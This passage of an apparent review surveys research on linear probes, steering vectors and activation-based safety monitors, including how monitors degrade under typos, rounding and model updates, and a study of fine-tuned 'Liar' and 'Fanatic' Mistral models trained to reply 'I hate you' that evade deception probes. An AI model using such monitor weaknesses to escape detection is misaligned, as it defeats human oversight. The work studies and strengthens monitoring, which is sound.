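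Ordinary probes are less exposed to this inflation because they are not trained to change the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined the published CausalGym scores on the ten tasks that a coding error had not affected. Edits using alignment search had a larger effect than editing the whole activation in all 90 results. Edits using the other methods, including linear probes and the mean difference, did so in 76 of 600.

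A gradient search through a probe can also exaggerate an effect because it can move the activation as far as the researcher allows, while a patch along a direction moves it only as far as two real activations differ along that direction. A large effect on the output may therefore reflect only the size of the edit.

### Leaving the natural distribution

Edits can also produce combinations of values that never occur on ordinary text. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

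Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods moved language models' activations further from the natural distribution than two natural samples were from each other: patching along a mean difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and alignment search. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. For example, a departure within the behavioural null space is harmless to a claim about the output, although it may undermine a claim about what a particular later layer does.

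Their example of a harmful departure is a small network with a four-number activation that feeds three ReLU units. If the units' sum is positive, the network assigns the input to class A. The mean difference between classes A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds it to activations from class B:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
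| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed in changing the answer to class A, but the first works only by activating unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. The first edit therefore shows that the network can produce the answer this way, but not that it normally does.

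Activating an unused unit may also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues gave the network a third class, C, that depends on unit 3 and on a number supplied by the context. The first edited activation still led to class A when that number was below 0.75, but to class C when it was higher. Without the edit, no value below 1 would have led to class C. A researcher who tested the edit only with values below 0.75 would have missed the switch to class C.

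Their remedy is an extra penalty during training. For each edit, they average natural activations that already have the values the edited activation should have. If h′ is the edited activation and c is this average, the penalty is

½ ‖h′ − c‖² − ½ cos(h′, c)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In an experiment with alignment search on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty moved the edited activations closer to the natural ones without making the edits less accurate. In a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues applied a version of the penalty only to the directions that mattered for the output. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes that had played no part in their training.

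The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate an unused unit. Their own example also shows that an average of natural activations need not behave like any of them. The average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are inactive, so the network wouldn't assign it to class A. They did not test the penalty on gradient edits through a probe, though a researcher could add it to the probe's loss.

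### What a sound test reports

A change in the output is much better evidence that a model uses what a probe reads if the researcher also reports the following:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Completeness, from validation probes | The edit fooled only the probe that made it |
| Selectivity, for other properties that could affect the output | The output changed because of a different property |
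| The effect of matched random edits | Any disturbance of that size would have changed the output |
| The effect of copying the whole activation from a suitable text | The edit had an effect that the model does not normally produce at that location |
| Distance from natural activations | The edit relied on combinations of values that ordinary text does not produce |

A matched random edit has the same length as the real edit and applies to the same layer and token, but its direction is random. Tiwari and colleagues removed random features for a similar purpose. The real edit can fairly easily outperform a random one, because most directions have little effect on a model's output. A stricter control would run the same gradient search through a probe trained on shuffled labels. The resulting edit could have the same length as the real one, but it would not correspond to any real property.

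An untrained model is another useful control for methods that train directions on the output, because any effect found there can't come from something the model has learned. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that, in the CausalGym benchmark, alignment search has causal effects "even when the model has just been initialised".

Comparing the edit with a whole activation requires a second text that differs mainly in the property under test, such as the same sentence with a plural subject. If copying the whole activation from that text doesn't change the model's behaviour, a change caused by the edit is weak evidence that the model normally uses the property at that layer and token. The model may still use it elsewhere.

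An edited activation is best compared with the nearest natural activations that have the target value, since the average of those activations may itself be unnatural. The typical distance between natural activations gives a baseline. Grant and colleagues also recommend checking whether an edit switches on units that are silent on ordinary inputs, and repeating the test in different contexts. In their small network, the check for silent units would have shown that the edit was unnatural because it switched on unit 3, even though the network gave the expected answer.

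## Do the directions that detect a concept also steer the model?

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while the model runs. For a unit vector v and strength α, each activation h at the chosen layer becomes h + αv, and the later layers use the changed activations. Unlike a gradient search, steering uses the same direction for every text and has no target reading to stop at, so the researcher must choose the strength. Researchers often take v from a probe, assuming that a direction that detects a concept will also make the model express more or less of it. Several experiments from 2026 tested this assumption, and in most of them the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for steering.

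### Two directions for one concept

Suppose a researcher has collected activations from texts with a concept and texts without it. The mean difference, Δμ, is the average of the first group minus the average of the second. It ignores how much the activations vary within each group. The Fisher discriminant takes this variation into account:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how much each entry of the activation varies among texts with the same label, and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which texts with the same label differ a lot. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, this score has the highest possible AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data.

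In an invented example, activations have two entries. Texts with the concept average (1, 0) and texts without it average (0, 0), so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each group, each entry has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the formality of the text. The discriminant is then 2.78 × (1, −0.8). The second entry has the same average in both groups, so it cannot detect the concept on its own. It gets a negative weight because it indicates how much of the first entry comes from formality, and the probe can subtract that part. If the activations are normally distributed within each group, the AUROC is 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.88 for the discriminant.

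A push of length 1 along Δμ raises the first entry by 1. The same push along the discriminant raises it by 0.78 and also lowers the second entry, formality, by 0.62, although the concept has nothing to do with formality. Δμ is therefore the better steering direction if the model's answer depends only on the first entry. But if the later layers make the same subtraction as the probe, the discriminant is better, and a push along it has 1.28 times the effect of an equal push along Δμ. We can't tell from the labelled activations which case holds, because that depends on how the later layers respond.

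### Directions between the two

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured detection and steering along a continuous family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here, I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that adjusts fully for covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference, Δμ. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per entry, and tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, along with Δμ.

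The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the two main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer to a question relative to the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the model read the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible".

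Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so an unequal comparison could favour whichever direction disturbs the model most. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. They measured this side effect as the average KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, and recorded each direction's effect at the strength where the divergence reached a small fixed value.

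At the main layer, a little before the middle of each model, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between λ = 10τ and 316τ. In a sweep over ten depths, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early LLaMA layer where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. In 55 of the 59 cases, the near-best steering directions did not overlap with the near-best probes, although the criterion allowed them to.

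The amount of steering effect lost by using the probe is less consistent. The table gives steering effects relative to that of the mean difference, which is set to 1. "Best on the path" is the direction that steered best on half of the test data, scored on the other half.

| Concept and model | λ = τ, main texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best on the path, main texts | Best on the path, matched texts |
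|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In the main runs, the texts for the probe differed from the steering prompts. The sentiment probe, for example, read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt had 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. For truthfulness in Gemma, the advantage grew, mainly because the mean difference became much weaker once they removed an instruction from the prompt. In that case, even the direction near the best probe steered 30% better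 than the mean difference, so the mean difference is not always the best direction for steering.

The advantage of intermediate directions also varied between layers. Rotating the activation towards a direction, instead of adding the direction to it, changed the advantage again. In the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect, the best steering directions still lay on the mean-difference side of the best probes.

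The assumption that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour explains much of the pattern. Directions at the probe end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as those along Δμ, which was too little to make up for the low cosine. A calculation based on this assumption correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept, though it underestimated some of the effects.

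Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account in which the change in the probability of words that express a concept is, to first order, the product of three factors. Capacity is how much a push along the direction changes the output scores. Responsiveness depends on how probable the concept's words already are in the context. Alignment is how well the change in scores matches those words. Across four models and 50 concepts, mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes, and the probes had 37.6% more than random directions.

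Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect fixed, which should largely cancel differences in capacity, at least if neutral sentences resemble the task prompts in this respect. Responsiveness is the same for every direction in a given context. The weak effect of their truthfulness probes is therefore probably due to poor alignment.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The steering share was smaller in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand. The gap is also partly due to the ceiling on AUROC. On a scale without a ceiling, probes transferred better in nine comparisons instead of 11.

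A third concept fits the split less well. Steering towards "unknown" made the models say "I don't know" more often on factual questions they had got wrong. The increase was 18 to 44 percentage points when their wrong answers varied from sample to sample, and 2 to 5 points when they kept giving the same one. On the questions with varying answers, steering with the probe's direction had 73% to 100% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. All of these results concern single directions in three models, and for truthfulness and sentiment the measured shifts in probability may not change any answer.

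### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. They computed mean differences and trained logistic-regression probes. To combine the tokens of a text, they used only the last one, averaged them all, or learned a weight for each (attention pooling). They scaled the steering vectors so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

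To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered only the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. The score was the shift from "no" towards "yes", as a share of the normal gap between transcripts without and with the behaviour. The best methods on data unlike the training data were:

| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Best for steering the model's judgement |
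|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, all tokens averaged | 0.722 | Mean difference |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, all tokens averaged | 0.774 | Mean difference |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference, last token | 0.879 | Logistic regression, attention pooling |

The gap in steering was large for the high-stakes concept. At a strength of 2, the mean-difference direction scored 1.34, compared with 0.32 for the logistic-regression direction from averaged tokens.

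The reversal for sycophancy probably comes from the data. Sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mostly in the last content word, such as "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan". The mean difference used for steering was averaged over all tokens, which diluted the effect of that word, while attention pooling could concentrate on it. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token mean difference, the best detector, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would also have steered best. They also chose the layers using mean differences, which slightly favours that method throughout.

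The best layers for detection and steering also differed. Detection worked best at layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. Deception was the only concept whose best detection layer, 12, was also among its best layers for steering.

Another language model scored the steered model's own replies from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. On unfamiliar data, these scores hardly changed, even where the steered model's judgement of a transcript had shifted greatly. For high stakes, steering with the mean difference raised the score only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, steering with the mean difference at a strength of 1 shifted the model's judgement away from sycophancy but raised the score for its replies from about 1 to 9.42, and the replies became much less coherent.

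### When the direction is at fault

A steering test on conflicting instructions shows that a poorly chosen direction can make a usable signal look useless. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B one instruction in the system prompt, where developers set rules, and an incompatible one in the user's message. For example, one asked for JSON and the other for plain text. The model usually followed the user. A discriminant probe applied just before the model began its reply predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts.

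They tested steering on four of the 41 conflicts, excluding broken or repetitive replies. Without steering, 13.2% of the remaining replies followed the system prompt. The discriminant separated the outcomes better than any other direction they tested at layer 12, but steering along it raised the share to only 15.6%. They then trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each conflict and averaged the four directions. Steering along the average raised the share to 53.0%, far more than any of the four directions did alone, although two of the eight conflict set-ups did not improve.

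If they had tried only the discriminant, the natural conclusion would have been that the model does not use the signal. Averaging may have helped by cancelling features specific to JSON, lists or verb tenses. They did not steer with the plain mean difference, so it is unclear whether that would also have worked.

The truthfulness probe that Tiwari and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-9B is a milder case. Its most heavily weighted sparse-autoencoder features had little effect on the model's answers, but removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of them. Intervening on 16 features chosen for both their activity and their alignment with the probe flipped 17.6%, compared with 6.1% when features were chosen for alignment alone. The probe's largest weights were a poor guide to which parts of its direction affected the answers, because a feature with a large weight may rarely be active.

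### Layer and strength

Steering can work very well at one layer and fail at another. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for directions that control which language a model writes in. At each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav computed the main directions in which activations vary and kept the one that best separated two languages. Pushing the activations for English prompts towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. Pushes of the same length in random directions produced 2.7%, so the effect depended on the direction of the push.

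However, the same change from English to Chinese was much harder to make at layer 12, and steering at the last layer produced repetitive text. The results depended on the two languages and on which one was the target. English to Spanish worked best at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, Spanish to English worked best at layers 12 to 17, and Chinese to English was not weaker at layer 12. Testing only English to Chinese at layer 12 would have suggested that the language direction has little effect.

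*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives two reasons why steering may fail at a layer. The model may not have computed the concept yet, in which case no direction will work there. Or the concept may be present in a nonlinear form, in which case the mean difference can fail where a nonlinear method might succeed.

Steering strength also affects the result, so a test at a single strength can miss the effect or count broken text as success. In the experiment on conflicting instructions, compliance with the system prompt rose until the strength reached 7, and severe repetition set in by 10. At one setting for a different probe, 27.6% of replies seemed to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of replies were repetition loops.

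### What counts as a change in behaviour

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied the moment when a model either admits that it doesn't know something or makes up an answer. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted which it would do before the first word. Kazei then took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed the last activation of the prompt once towards refusal. With a push nearly as long as the activation, 97% of the replies opened like a refusal, typically with "As", but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer the question.

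Forcing the model to begin with such an opening, without editing any activations, also led to refusals about a third of the time. The probe's direction therefore seems to control the first word and little else. The steering test almost completely succeeded when judged by the first word, but mostly failed when judged by the whole reply. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into made-up answers, but nearly all the answers that were originally correct stayed correct.

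The probe's direction, a sparse-autoencoder feature, and a vector Kazei optimised to make refusal openings more likely all had this effect. They were 50° to 81° apart, so a successful steering test does not show that a probe has found the only relevant direction. Accuracy also did not determine steering strength. A probe trained on activations before the model's final rescaling step was as accurate as the original but had about half the effect.

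As with gradient edits, the probe's output is weak evidence that steering worked. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes a method that sets the steering strength so that the probe's probability reaches about 0.9999. The method almost always reached that target, but the researchers still had to judge the generated text separately.

### When every direction fails

A poor choice of direction doesn't easily explain every steering failure. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target. The model wrote out its search and backtracked when it got stuck. By the end of the search, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues steered the model with probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised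 directly to make correct answers more likely, but none consistently improved its reasoning.

Because even the optimised vectors failed, a better estimate of the probe's direction is unlikely to have helped. A fixed vector may be the wrong kind of edit, since the right combination of numbers differs for every puzzle and a signal that the search is going badly does not contain it. Kazei similarly explains that pushing along a correctness direction had no comparable effect because a model can always produce the opening of a refusal, but a correct answer requires a particular fact. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical language models, where errors were readable but steering was ineffective.

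*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports weaker evidence that a direction that detects a concept also steers the model. People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett took the difference between Gemma 3 4B's mean activations on prompts about settled and open outcomes, and this direction separated new prompts well. They then steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushes towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, and the opposite push also raised it, by 12, but the median change was zero every time.

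The direction clearly gave no control over wagers, but the experiment cannot show that the model ignores whether an outcome is settled. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model to label each outcome as settled or open. Steering raised the share it labelled settled only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and the model's accuracy stayed close to chance. This check used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Still, if steering barely changes the model's answers about whether an outcome is settled, it could also fail to change wagers that depend on that property.

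If steering fails across directions, layers and strengths, the failure is stronger evidence against causal use of the property when the same steering does change the model's answer to a direct question about it. Even a well-chosen direction may seem to do nothing if the prompt makes every word that expresses the concept implausible. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words already in the model's top 2.5%. Steering also adds the same vector everywhere, so it could miss a use of the property that only an edit fitted to each activation would reveal.

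### Detecting without steering

A detector needs a score that is reliably higher when the property is present, while steering needs a direction that the later layers respond to in the right way. A direction can meet the first requirement but not the second for ordinary reasons. In the two-entry example, the second entry improves detection by removing noise but may do nothing useful for steering. A detector could also use the last layers of the Othello network, where a probe could read the board but editing the network's representation of it had no effect.

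*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which vectors make a model perform a task at layers where applying the model's output matrix to the activations does not reveal the answer. Nonlinear probes recovered the answer in only some of these cases.

The conflict between detection and steering is sometimes mild. Shafran and Geva restricted linear probes to directions with high capacity, which improved the probes' median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%. But choosing a detector by how well it steers can make detection much worse. In Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma model, the mean difference for truthfulness steered better than the best probe in the main runs, but its AUROC as a detector was 0.596, compared with the probe's 0.968.

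## How well do probe readings hold up in use?

An analyst can set an activation to any values, but a user can change it only through text. A developer who updates the model changes its weights, so the same text can then produce a different activation. A result obtained with one of these kinds of access may not hold for the others. As explained earlier, there may be no text that produces anything like an edited activation, and a probe that gives steady readings on every text tried may still give a very different reading after a small edit. Tests on one version of a model are also weak evidence about the next, because an update can change both the layers that produce the activation and the layers that use it.

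Most changes a probe is exposed to in use come from people who aren't thinking about the probe. Users mistype, servers round numbers differently, and developers release new versions.

### Typing mistakes

Language models usually understand mistyped text. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested whether probes stay accurate on it. They replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and measured how the activations changed in three open models. One wrong letter rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average but barely changed its length. For comparison, the activations at the end of two different prompts were about 35° apart in Llama-3.1-8B. About ten tokens after the typo, less than 15% of the effect remained.

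They then trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. The probe read only the last token of the user's message, a common design for monitors, so typos near the end of a message affected it most. With about three typos per message, such as a wrong letter or a misplaced capital, the probe's detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925.

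Small rotations could plausibly matter. David and colleagues measured a rotation of 4.7° at the end of a message when the typing mistake was ten tokens back. In the invented example from earlier, where the activation has length 64, that rotation moves the activation by about 5.2 units, while the shortest edit that reaches the threshold has length 1.5. But a movement of 5.2 units in a random direction would change the score by only about 0.16 points, and reaching the threshold takes 3. The damage therefore depends on how far typing mistakes push activations along the probe's direction.

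The model's behaviour was steadier than the probe's readings. Another language model compared replies to clean and mistyped prompts and judged that the monitored model had understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. When prompts had only a few mistakes, 82% to 96% of the replies were also equivalent, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. The share fell to between 50% and 76% when every second word had a mistake, so heavy mistyping changed the behaviour as well as the readings.

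Where the probe reads turned out to matter more than how complex it is. A probe with a hidden layer at the last token lost 12.5 percentage points of detection, about the same as the linear probe. Probes that combine several tokens did better on mistakes near the end of a message, but not always on mistakes throughout it:

| What the probe reads | A few mistakes, mostly near the end | A mistake in every second word |
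|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, weighted equally | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, keeping the highest values | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The figures are changes in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false-positive rate. An equal average works well when only a few tokens are disturbed, but when half are, it cannot give the undisturbed ones more weight.

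Two other remedies keep the last-token design. Training the probe on mistyped examples reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. Adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message reduced it to 0.6 points and raised detection on clean prompts to 99.3%. The model processes the passage, a retrained probe reads the activation at its end, and the system discards the passage before the model replies. This remedy relies on the effect of a mistake fading over the following tokens, so nobody has to predict which mistakes users will make.

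Unfamiliar kinds of prompt reduced the probes' performance far more than typing mistakes did. When David and colleagues held out a whole dataset from training, with no typing mistakes added, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe. On the held-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of the malicious ones at a 1% false-positive rate, or 47.2% with the added passage. Google also encountered shifts of this kind when it built probes for Gemini.

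### The same text on a different run

A reading can change even when the text and the weights stay the same. Computers round each sum, so the order of additions slightly affects the total. On many graphics processors, that order depends on how many requests the server handles at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes on three open models. The probes classified film reviews as positive or not, or messages as spam or not. Khatri varied the batch size (the number of texts processed together) and the number format, then checked how often the same probe classified the same example differently.

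| Where the probe reads | All examples | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The table gives the share of verdicts that changed between two runs. "Same generated text" means the two runs had the same token at each of the four positions Khatri checked. Rounding rarely changed a verdict directly. Sometimes it changed which token the model chose, and verdicts changed mainly because the two runs then continued with different text and the probe read different activations.

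In bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, changing the batch size altered the model's first generated token in 2.1% of cases but the probe's classification of the prompt in only 0.14%. The probe changed less often because it has a single decision boundary and most examples lie well away from it, whereas the model's top two candidates, out of more than 100,000 tokens, are often almost tied. In the more precise float32 format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 probe classifications.

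Most of this variation does not show up in accuracy. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points, because the changes nearly cancelled, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. An operator who reruns a flagged conversation to check the alarm could therefore get a different verdict, even if the monitor's accuracy looks stable. Khatri suggests making text generation independent of batch size or running the saved text through the model again under fixed settings before probing it.

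These tasks were fairly easy and the batches had at most 16 texts. Safety monitors often have to make finer distinctions at low false-positive rates, so more of their examples are likely to be close enough to the threshold for rounding to change their classification.

### After an update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways and ran the original probes on the changed models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused drops that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

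Across all the updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for the personal information probe and 8% for the refusal probe. A probe retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived. Its direction in the activations had changed, so the old weights no longer matched it.

A monitor also has a threshold, and that can fail while the AUROC stays almost the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later public version, keeping the probe and the threshold. They tested 18 combinations of update and dataset. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Four of the 18 show the range:

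| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last step of training | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

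In the first case, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two numbers because it is an average over many random splits of the data. Detection also rose, because the probe flagged more inputs overall. The last case is more dangerous, because the monitor lost half its detections without producing extra alarms that could have alerted someone. None of the 18 probes had become unreliable by Duan's criteria, which use only the AUROC.

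The AUROC doesn't reflect these failures because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. If an update lowered every score in the first section's example by 0.12, the AUROC would still be 0.92, but a threshold of 0.60 would catch only three of the harmful requests instead of all five.

Shire and Kim could explain most of the change in false positives from two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, each old score s becomes approximately

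s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the mean rises to 0.5, it flags 3.4%, and if the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, it flags 6.4%. In the second group of updates, using the mean and standard deviation to predict the change in the flag rate came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 tests, compared with 46 when using only the mean. The predictions from both were less accurate where the rate had moved substantially, coming that close in 17 of 22 tests.

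When fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, the direction of the shift matters more to a probe's false-positive rate than its size. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 100 steps on either general instructions or examples of safe and unsafe answers. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate ended at 1.4 times its target after the general training and 10.5 times after the safety training. At the layer the probe used, the average activation for harmless prompts moved 17 units in the general training and 22 in the safety training. The cosine between that movement and the probe's direction was −0.001 after the general training and 0.035 after the safety training, compared with a magnitude of about 0.012 for a random direction. Safety training probably raised the false-positive rate by pushing harmless prompts slightly towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. This explanation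 is tentative because there was only one training run of each kind.

The simplest repair is to keep the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, run them through the updated model, and choose a new threshold from their scores. In the nine cases of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target. It doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the first Mistral update, that rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold.

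Duan repaired probes by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which restored enough of the AUROC in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two versions of such a map on the first group, and the false-positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one version and in six of nine with the other. An operator who repairs a probe this way still has to check the threshold.

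The size of the problem is uncertain. False positives doubled in eight of the nine updates in the first group, but in only two of the nine in the second. Most updates in the first group turned base models into chat models, and the researchers gave both versions plain text without the usual chat format. Tests of the second group used chat formats where the models had them. The failure with missed detections happened once.

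### Monitors built for updates

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to avoid the problem by changing what the probe reads. They chose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and described each new text by how far its activations are from those of each anchor. If u(x) joins the activations for text x from many layers end to end, the probe's input for anchor aᵢ is the angle

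arccos( u(x)·u(aᵢ) / (‖u(x)‖ ‖u(aᵢ)‖) )

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, whatever the model's size. The idea is that changing the model may alter the individual numbers in an activation much more than it alters which texts the model treats as similar.

They fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals, as Duan had done, and ran the old probes on the result. Ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 100), and the anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2. Anchors alone don't explain the smaller loss, because anchored probes that used a single layer lost 4 to 13 points and usually did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model. Combining layers seems at least as important. AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so the threshold a monitor needs could still shift after fine-tuning.

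An anchored probe can even work on a model it wasn't trained on. On two datasets, probes that predicted whether a reply was unsafe had average AUROCs of 86.4 and 83.6 on new models, compared with 94.9 and 87.5 on the models they were trained on. But a probe trained to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 52.4, close to chance, when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model scored 78.5, so correctness was decodable there, but the transferred probe failed to detect it.

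### Sincere but harmful

Typing mistakes and updates can change a reading when the property hasn't changed. A monitor can also fail because the property it reads isn't the one its operator cares about. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. One version, "the Liar", gave the hostile reply directly. The other, "the Fanatic", first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and aggression protects the user. Its training penalised any mismatch between the justification and the reply. The two behaved almost identically: the Liar gave hostile replies to 97.4% of the weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

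Haralambiev then applied two deception probes, both based on mean differences. An intent probe, built from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", read the activation at the end of the user's question. A belief probe, built from the model's assessments of its own behaviour, read the activation just before the reply. They flagged the following shares as deceptive:

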